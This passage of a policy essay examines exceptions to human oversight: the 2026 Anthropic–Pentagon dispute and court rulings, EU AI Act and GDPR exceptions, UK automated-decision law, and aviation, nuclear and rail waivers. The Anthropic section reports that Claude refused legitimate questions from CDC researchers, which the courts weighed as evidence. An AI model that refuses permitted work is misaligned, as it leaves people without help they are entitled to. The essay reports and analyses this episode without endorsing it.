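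The dispute was therefore about who could widen the permission. Under "all lawful uses", the remaining limits would be the law and the Pentagon's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. If it loosened those rules, Claude could be used for more without a new negotiation. Under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would decide whether to widen the permission. It is an unelected private company, and it had just given up most of its other restrictions at a customer's request.

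If Anthropic's objection on weapons was about reliability, the parties could have compromised by agreeing that the limit would lapse once Claude met a set error rate in field trials. They would still have needed to define "autonomous weapons", a term that Just Security points out has no settled meaning. A test could not have resolved the surveillance dispute, which is about what the government should be allowed to know about its citizens.

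### The government's measures

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would name the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

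Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had ordinary ways to end the relationship, such as terminating the agreement for convenience or declining to award new contracts. The Pentagon did cancel the agreement, which was worth up to $200 million, but the designation went further by barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

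The Pentagon had a reason to care about Anthropic's terms for contractors as well as its own contract. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, and so would hold back the companies that build the Pentagon's weapons (reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). However, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter commercial terms, which would matter if a contractor bought Claude as an ordinary customer. His concern doesn't explain why Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic extended to companies whose use of Claude had nothing to do with the military.

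### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. It won in California on 27 August but lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 25 September.

| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which law did Hegseth use? | Section 3252, on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
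| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes, because the law concerns an "adversary" | No, because the law covers "any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it responded to the failed negotiations |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, the need was urgent and Anthropic could reply afterwards |
| Does the designation stand? | No | Yes |

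The appeals court's decision depended on how it read the word "manipulate". The law it applied covers the risk that somebody may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulation even when the company's intentions are good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as requiring the same malicious intent as the law in the California case, according to Steptoe.

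The judges also differed about the evidence. The D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and on Anthropic's concerns about a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the CDC had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found that, before the government acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

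The refusals at the agency are evidence that built-in limits can stop legitimate work, although the military uses a different version of Claude. The concern about the operation is weaker evidence, because nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision because it found Hegseth's judgement reasonable, a lower standard than proof that the risk was large. The California court said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Neither ruling settles who should control the uses of a military AI system.

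Because of the D.C. ruling, contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and possibly stop using it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

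### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. He was pressing for a deal, so his claim is weak evidence of what those suppliers thought. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" reportedly included in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his description isn't reliable evidence of what the contract says. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

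The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If that estimate is right, keeping the limit by refusing the clause could cost Anthropic at least ten times as much as losing the agreement.

In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that this will discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The argument is plausible, but rivals' behaviour doesn't yet prove it. Hegseth had demanded the clause from every AI supplier in January, before he designated Anthropic, so some may have accepted it simply to win the work. Anthropic kept its limits and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small company that sells mainly to the military would be much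 less able to afford to refuse.

### A limit the supplier can't check

Anthropic says that once the military has deployed Claude, the company can't see how anyone uses it, enforce the usage policy or switch the model off. The Pentagon eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. But if Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, it would probably learn of a breach of its limits only from a leak or a news report.

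A penalty does little to deter if it can rarely be enforced. In the hospital example, if the hospital detects only one in ten unchecked reports, a £10 fee costs the company an average of £1 for each one, so releasing ordinary reports unchecked would again be cheaper.

A supplier can avoid this problem by training the model to refuse, since a refusal works without anyone reporting a breach. But the model may misunderstand the task and refuse something the contract allows, perhaps in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes trained refusals legally risky for a supplier, because the majority treated them as manipulation.

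An independent audit would avoid both difficulties. The military version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. An auditor with security clearance could read a sample of the high-scoring prompts and tell both parties how many involved a prohibited use, without revealing the operations.

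## How laws write exceptions to human oversight

Patients have no say in the contract between a hospital and its reporting company, so they depend on the law for any guarantee that a person will check their X-rays. The two most important laws in Europe are the EU's AI Act, which regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that computers make about people. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened that restriction in 2026. All of these laws contain exceptions, some of which need a court's agreement, while others are left to the organisation that saves money by using them.

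| Exception | Trigger | Approver | Time limit | Record | Reversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police start live face recognition without a court's approval (AI Act, Article 5) | Urgency, for one of the listed purposes | A court or independent authority, afterwards | Police must ask within 24 hours | Reasons for asking late; notice to two regulators | After a refusal, police stop at once and delete the data |
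| Officials act on a biometric match that two people have not confirmed (AI Act, Article 14) | A law treats the double check as disproportionate | The legislature | None | None in the article | None in the article |
| A high-risk system enters use before its assessment is finished (AI Act, Article 46) | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | The national market regulator | A "limited period" | Notice to the European Commission and other member states | The regulator withdraws permission if the Commission finds it unjustified |
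| A computer takes a significant decision alone (GDPR, Article 22) | A contract needs it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents | Usually the organisation itself | None | None in the article | In most cases, a person reviews the decision on request |
| UK police withhold the usual safeguards for an automated decision | Applying them would, for example, harm an investigation | The police force itself | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | None in the section | A person reconsiders the decision |

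### The duty to make oversight possible

The AI Act's general rule on human oversight covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or read medical images. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reverse its output and stop it. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy.

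Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. An organisation can therefore move its staff from approving actions to watching them without using an exception, as long as it can argue that watching is enough for the level of risk.

The article sets one firm requirement, for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exemption doesn't require an emergency, and it covers many of the most likely users of the technology.

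*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on what overseers must do. In the final Act, Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not limit how many cases each person may oversee. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Society of Radiology, calls for research on mental load in health care so that regulators can set workable thresholds. Until regulators set them, a hospital can give one radiologist far too many reports and still claim to have assigned an overseer.

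### Which duties apply now

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Article 5, police use of live face recognition | In force since February 2025 |
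| Articles 14 and 26, human oversight | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 46, use before assessment | Not among the postponed parts, but it has nothing to waive until the rules on high-risk systems apply |
| GDPR Article 22 | In force since May 2018 |
| The UK's looser rule | In force since 5 February 2026 |

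The EU said it delayed the duty mainly because the technical standards were late and countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. It postponed the duty because it lacked the capacity to apply it, much as English hospitals treated patients in corridors because they lacked beds. The legislature decided this openly, so it was not drift. But it gave no evidence about how safely the systems work without oversight.

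If a company puts a system on the market before the new date in December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only once the design changes significantly. Until then, the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppliers therefore have a reason to release products before the December 2027 date and then avoid significant changes, even ones that would make the products safer.

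### Police use before a court agrees

Article 5 bans police from using live face recognition and similar systems in public places, except for three purposes. Police may use them to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must also have passed its own law allowing such use.

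Police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In an urgent case, they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that they must keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not ask earlier. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

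This is the most complete exception in the table, but the 24-hour limit applies only to the request. The Act sets no deadline for the court's answer, although national law could. Suppose police scan faces at a railway station from 6 p.m. to midnight to find a kidnapped child. They could send the request at 5 p.m. the next day. If the court refused, the police would have to delete the data, but that could not undo a wrongful arrest. Even so, the court has more power than Congress has over the Pentagon's weapon waivers, which Congress is only notified of.

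Police can also avoid the strict rule by waiting. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban covers live identification but not searches of earlier recordings. The Act counts identification after a short delay as live, to stop police from evading the ban by pausing for a few minutes. Article 26 will generally require police to request approval for a search of yesterday's recording, either beforehand or within 48 hours, but only from December 2027. Data protection law still applies to such searches.

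Nobody appears to have published an EU-wide count of authorisations, refusals or urgent uses begun before authorisation, although the Act requires annual reports on use. A June 2026 notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*, concerns a separate report on whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Breaking Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Each country also decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, including the police.

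### Use before the assessment is finished

A high-risk system normally needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone may sell or use it. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a system into use sooner for exceptional reasons of public security, or to protect life and health, the environment or key infrastructure. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*.

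In an emergency, police and civil protection services may start using an AI system without permission, but they must request it "without undue delay" during or after the use. The article sets no deadline in hours. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

The regulator may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the human oversight duty in Article 14. The exception therefore waives the finished proof of compliance but keeps the oversight duty, as the Pentagon's waiver removes a senior review but still requires the weapon to be tested. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and silence counts as agreement. This avoids delay in urgent cases, but an understaffed regulator in another member state could miss the deadline and so approve a permission it had never read.

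The article does not define how long a "limited period" is or prohibit a second one. The medical director in the night-scan example could not rely on the article anyway, because only the exceptions in product-specific safety laws apply to products such as medical devices.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR sets a stricter default than the AI Act. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

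Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may not need an exception. If an employee approves each of the computer's decisions, the organisation can argue that a person decided and that Article 22 does not apply. If the argument succeeds, it owes the customer none of the safeguards attached to the exceptions, so a nominal reviewer can leave people with less protection than a fully automated system would.

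The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the decision was the bank's. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could not have learned the reasons, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank would not have been able to.

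Under SCHUFA, whether the law applies depends on how people use a computer's output, regardless of their job descriptions. By the same reasoning, the hospital's AI report might count as the decision if emergency doctors nearly always followed it, although no court has settled that. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

Judges can still disagree about whether the same reviewers played a meaningful role. Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and told the Dutch courts that its staff had examined the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the appeal court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

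Fines do not always change the practice. Italy's data protection regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders could not get a person to review automated decisions about their work. It fined the company another €5 million in 2024, again partly over automated decisions. No one has counted how many decisions across the EU rely on each of the three exceptions, so these cases can't show whether abuse is common.

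### Britain's looser rule

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender no longer has to show that an automated refusal is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent, but it must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

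Utah suspended its rules for one company for a limited time. Britain changed the default for every organisation with no end date, so automated decisions that used to need an exception no longer need one. The new British articles do not require an organisation to show that its system is accurate before it removes human reviewers, although general data protection duties still apply.

The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data. A significant automated decision that uses such data needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. The change therefore does little for the night-scan hospital if it is British and its reports count as decisions.

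Police have more freedom, because they may withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation, public security or other people's rights, among other reasons, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. They don't need an outside body's approval, and the person affected may not know there was anything to contest.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

In the UK, a decision is now "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The law does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's behaviour or reliability. Ministers can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of involvement, such as token reviews, do or do not count as meaningful.

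The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version by the end of the year and a statutory code after that. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, human involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. Similarly, under EU regulators' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A "token gesture" does not count.

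Under this test, the hospital's noon reread comes too late to count as meaningful involvement in the night's reports. A batch check before release could count if the radiologist had time to open the images. A radiologist who clicked "approve" on 100 reports in five minutes would fail the test, but the log would look the same as a careful radiologist's unless it recorded the time spent.

British law applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in, even if the officer never looked at it.

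### Token review or no review

Critics of strict rules argue that organisations keep a reviewer to satisfy the law, whether or not the reviewer checks anything. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, offers some support. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations instead call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", because the legal term applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

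The same assessment reports that 55% of AI uses in UK financial firms involved automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most of the systems therefore leave people some role, and how far the law applies depends on whether that role is real. Of the businesses that use AI, 84% said they check its output, but only 67% reported significant checking. Because the businesses were describing their own practices, the share that checks properly may be lower.

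The figures show that people label systems in ways that keep them outside the rule. They do not prove that firms chose the labels to avoid the rule, since some reviewers do make the decision. The Uber case and the coding-agent data are better evidence that a person can approve decisions without checking them.

A looser rule could give more real protection with fewer staff, despite the worry that it removes the reason to employ reviewers. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 automated decisions a month. Under the old rule, staff might have glanced at each one for 30 seconds, which takes about 83 hours. Under the looser rule, if 2% of applicants ask for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the lender needs only 50 hours, and those 200 people get a proper review, which nobody got before.

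Human review on request protects only people who know about the decision, suspect a mistake and have the energy to complain. If a lender has staff for only 50 hours of review and requests rise from 2% to 6% of decisions, it will need 150 hours. Reviews will then become slow or superficial, and the safeguard will fail just when many people think the system is wrong.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how badly a right to object can work as the main safeguard. From 2016 a computer compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual tax records, and people had to disprove the debts it calculated. Previously, staff had investigated differences between the two. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 470,000 debts. The lack of human review was not the only cause, since the calculation was unlawful, but reviewers might have noticed that averaging a year's income gave wrong results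 for people with irregular work.

The UK rule is too new for comparable data. The ICO has already asked employers to review their use of automated recruitment, according to Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, but this request does not show whether employers have cut reviewers since February. Because the UK and the EU had nearly the same rule until February, researchers could compare lenders that operate in both. If these lenders cut review staff faster in Britain, and British applicants then win a larger share of their appeals, the looser rule probably removed checks that were catching mistakes. If staffing falls but a random sample of decisions shows no more errors than before, most of the lost reviews were probably token.

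## How aviation, nuclear power and transport limit exceptions by time and evidence

The EU's AI Act lets a national regulator permit an unassessed system for a "limited period" but doesn't specify how many days. The rule for an airline with a broken landing light is much more exact, setting a repair deadline and specifying who may extend it. Nuclear plants, railways and road hauliers also work under exceptions to their normal safety rules, some of which go back decades.

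### Flying with broken equipment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires all equipment that affects an airliner's airworthiness to work before take-off. The exception is equipment on the airline's *minimum equipment list*, which names the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. For instance, an aircraft that won't fly at night may be allowed to fly without a working landing light.

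Under the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), an FAA board writes a master list for each type of aircraft. An airline's own list may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Anyone who wants to add an item must explain, among other things, how losing it would affect the crew's workload and which further failure would then be most critical. Most items fall into one of four repair categories.

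| Category | Time allowed for the repair, not counting the day of discovery | Extension the airline may grant itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Set separately for each item | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

An airline that extends a repair deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval. If the time runs out, the aircraft may not fly until mechanics make the repair. At NASA, by contrast, the same manager waived the O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row.

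The airline also needs a plan for ending exceptions, covering how it will get the parts, mechanics and hangar space to finish repairs on time. A supervisor must review the reason for each delay.

These deadlines apply to each broken item, but no rule limits how many repairs an airline may postpone at once. *FAA’s Oversight of American Airlines’ Maintenance Programs* (2010), by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the airline had an average of 298 postponed repairs open each day in 2004 and 394 in the first five months of 2008. The average per aircraft rose by 43%, from 0.42 to 0.60.

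An airline can increase its use of the exception by a third without missing a deadline. The average number of open repairs equals the number postponed each day multiplied by the average number of days each one waits. An airline that postpones 40 repairs a day has 300 open if each waits 7.5 days and 400 if each waits 10 days, and all 400 can still be within the limit for category C.

The FAA's inspectors had counted the postponed repairs but had not looked at which parts were involved or why the number was rising. They had also not inspected the airline's use of its list for almost seven years, although they were supposed to inspect it every five. Since January 2007 the airline had reported at least 13 cases of misuse to the FAA, including one in which it postponed repairing a navigation component that was not on the list.

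By November 2009 the figure was back to 0.42 per aircraft. The decline began soon after a complaint to the FAA and an overdue inspection, so scrutiny may have helped. But American also retired an aircraft type in 2009, which could have removed some of the less reliable aircraft. The auditors found no immediate danger to flights. They counted postponed repairs, but not how often the airline gave itself a second period to complete them.

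The FAA has had trouble following its own rules too. Fortune (2026) reported that a February 2026 audit found the agency had too few staff to properly oversee maintenance at United Airlines. Inspectors had sometimes improperly replaced on-site visits with virtual inspections. A staff shortage can cause the same kind of change at a hospital, but at the FAA it affected the people who were supposed to enforce the limits.

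### Safety equipment out of service at a nuclear plant

A US reactor's licence limits how long the reactor can run without each important piece of safety equipment. If one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators fails, the operators typically have 72 hours to repair it. If they can't, they typically have six hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours to bring the reactor to cold shutdown.

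If the company misses the deadline, it loses revenue for each day the reactor is shut, about $960,000 for a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour. This gives the company a strong reason to keep spare parts and repair crews ready, even if the generator will probably not be needed.

Shutting down a reactor also carries some risk, and it may take power off the grid during a heatwave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can therefore issue a *notice of enforcement discretion*, agreeing not to enforce a licence limit for a short time. Under the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, a reactor may receive one while it is running or starting up and, under specific conditions, while it is shut down.

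The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists every notice since 2000. The totals below leave out two refusals and 54 notices from July 2002 that named individual employees at the Dresden plant in Illinois.

| Period | Notices | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2003 | 61 | 15 |
| 2004–2014 | 45 | 4 |
| 2015 to early December 2025 | 24 | 2 |

The number of notices peaked at 20 in 2003 and has not exceeded five in any year since 2015. Reactor closures explain little of the fall, because the country had about 104 working reactors in the early 2000s and still has more than 90.

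The plants may have become better at keeping within their limits, but the limits have also changed. Since 2007 the NRC has let a growing number of plants extend some repair times, to as much as 30 days, if a risk calculation supports it. A plant with 30 days to repair a generator rarely needs a notice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many hours each plant spent with safety equipment out of service.

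Exceptions can disappear from the count when a regulator raises the limit, as happened at the Turkey Point plant in Florida. In July 2014 its cooling water became too warm for its licence, and the NRC issued a notice, then an extension eight days later. In August it raised the permanent limit from 100°F to 104°F (38°C to 40°C) through a formal licence amendment supported by a safety analysis. This was an authorised expansion, but operating between the old and new limits no longer required a notice, so the absence of notices did not show that the water had cooled.

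The two refusals on the list, in 2012 and 2013, are also weak evidence of how strict the NRC is, because a company that expects a refusal may never make a formal request.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

The rules for twin-engine aircraft are probably the best example of authorised expansion. By default, these aircraft had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine, which kept them off the most direct routes across the North Atlantic. FAA (2008) still uses the 60-minute limit to define where their *extended operations*, or ETOPS, begin.

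Airlines had a strong financial reason to want the rule changed. A twin-engine Boeing 767 burned about 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour than the three-engine Lockheed L-1011 on the same route. When a Boeing engineer raised the idea of an exemption in 1980, the head of the FAA answered that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed it. The FAA allowed the exemption in 1985 because jet engines had become much more reliable.

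*ETOPS Redefined* (Chiles, 2007) describes how the FAA extended, in steps, how far twin-engine airliners could fly from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flying time. After limited permission for 75 minutes in the Caribbean, the FAA set out in 1985 how an airline could qualify for 120 minutes. It later allowed 180 minutes, and then 207 in special cases. Each main step required a lower rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, measured over 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine.

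| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

The last column is a simple calculation that assumes the two engines fail independently. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight and D the length of the diversion, both in hours. Either engine can fail first, with a chance of about 2 × r × T. The other must then fail during the diversion, with a chance of about r × D. Together, the chance is

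2 × r² × T × D.

Doubling the diversion time doubles the risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter because that rate is squared in the calculation. By asking for more reliable engines at each step, the FAA more than offset the added risk of longer diversions.

For the 120-minute step, the FAA requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. At the highest permitted shutdown rate, about 12 shutdowns would occur in that time, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The FAA can accept fewer hours if the manufacturer offers other evidence. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before the aircraft had carried paying passengers, based on testing and experience with earlier aircraft. This was bolder than the 1985 decision because the FAA used tests to predict what it had previously measured in service.

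By about 2000 the fleet's rate was 0.01, half the limit for 180 minutes, according to Defense Daily. At that rate, an aircraft on eight-hour flights would have an engine shut down about once every 6,200 flights.

No airliner appears to have been lost because both engines failed independently on an extended route. That alone is weak evidence that the rule is strict enough, because double failures should be so rare that even a rule several times too loose might have produced no accident. The count of single-engine shutdowns is stronger evidence because they are thousands of times more common.

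The calculation fails if one cause stops both engines. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus on an extended route leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped. The pilots glided to the Azores, and all 306 people survived. The safety case in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) covers engine reliability, running out of fuel, fires in the cargo hold and loss of cabin pressure. A long diversion is safe only if the fire-suppression system lasts as long as the flight to the airport.

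Regulators have also narrowed the permission when the evidence changed. In 2018, after airlines found cracked compressor blades in some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787, the FAA cut the maximum diversion time for the affected aircraft from 330 minutes to 140. Airlines had to reroute some ocean flights or use other aircraft for them, but they could keep flying the affected 787s elsewhere.

### Automated track inspection on US railways

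The evidence is more disputed on the railways. US rules generally require railways to inspect busy main track visually twice a week. Railways also use sensors on trains to measure *track geometry*, such as the distance between the rails and whether they are level, and want these measurements to replace some visual inspections.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approved trials in 2018. In January 2021 it gave the freight railway BNSF a waiver for two territories. According to the Fifth Circuit (2023), the FRA said BNSF could ask to add other territories if the waiver succeeded in the first two. Defects fell and BNSF asked to expand the waiver, but the FRA refused. The court sent the refusal back to the agency in 2023. In June 2024 it overturned a second refusal because the agency had again failed to give a valid reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNSF Can Expand Track Inspection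 Technology, Fifth Circuit Says* (2024).

A test for expansion can therefore restrict the regulator as well as the company. Once BNSF had met the stated conditions, the FRA needed a good reason to refuse. This protects companies from arbitrary refusals, but a regulator who chooses the wrong test may have trouble correcting it later.

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked for a waiver covering all its members. FRA (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December 2025 and opened the waiver to every railway, including commuter lines.

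| Term | What the railways proposed | What the FRA granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated inspections | Once a month | At least once a month |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediate action |
| Return to twice-weekly visual inspections | After two months over the defect limit | From the next inspection week |

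The FRA allows up to 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe ones per 100 miles tested. If a group of lines exceeds either limit, the railway must return that group to twice-weekly inspections until the defect rates improve. The railway must also report every month and tell the FRA within 24 hours of any derailment on the lines. The waiver lasts five years, but the FRA can pause or cancel it earlier, even if a railway has kept to the terms.

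The Long Island Rail Road has had a waiver with no end date since the 1970s. Two other commuter railways had similar waivers that expired in 2022, and by December 2025 the FRA had not decided whether to renew them.

The new waiver's automatic return to the default rule is unusually strict, but the defect limits that trigger it cover only track geometry, which leaves out much of the danger. The track workers' union says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that only people can detect the rest, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). If fewer visual inspections let other defects go unnoticed for longer, the count of geometry defects could stay low, and the FRA would have to find the problem through derailments, its own inspections or the railways' other reports.

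The industry's main statistic covers only geometry defects, so it does not resolve this objection. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* quotes a spokesman for the trade group as saying the technology has in some cases reduced these defects by 90%. Both figures could be right. A 90% fall in a quarter of all defects would be a large gain, but it would not show any improvement in the other three-quarters.

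If one of those defects appears at a random time and the next visual inspection catches it, it goes undetected for an average of 1.75 days with twice-weekly inspections and 3.5 days with weekly ones. With the twice-monthly inspections the railways proposed, the average would be more than a week. Whether the extra time matters depends on how fast the defect gets worse, which these figures don't show.

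The railways say safety improved in long tests by the freight railways BNSF and Norfolk Southern, even with visual inspections only twice a month, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. The FRA found only "potential safety benefits" in the trials as a whole. Several of the railways never went below the required number of visual inspections, so their results could show that adding sensors helps but not that cutting visual inspections is safe.

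The railways also decide how to group their lines for the defect count. A 100-mile line with five geometry defects would fail alone, but it would pass if the railway grouped it with another 300 miles that had only two. The FRA tells railways to consider similar routes and traffic, and lets them change the groups only once a year. It also forbids them to reduce the number of defects on paper by lowering speed limits just before a test and then raising them again without repairs.

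The union's president, Tony Cardwell, objects to any cut in visual inspections but considers the limits a success for his members. In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, Cardwell (2025) calls the reduction "tightly controlled, temporary, and subject to immediate reversal". The union has an interest in keeping inspectors' jobs, as the railways do in cutting costs. Union members had also sent the FRA photographs and reports of defects that they said sensors would miss.

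Visual inspection can also miss defects. In 2021 a passenger train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. Federal investigators partly blamed worn rail and other defects that BNSF's inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Sensors could give inspectors like him more time to look for defects that only people can find, if the railway did not employ fewer inspectors instead. The article also reports that the FRA had fully adopted only five of the 81 recommendations it received from those investigators between 2015 and 2024.

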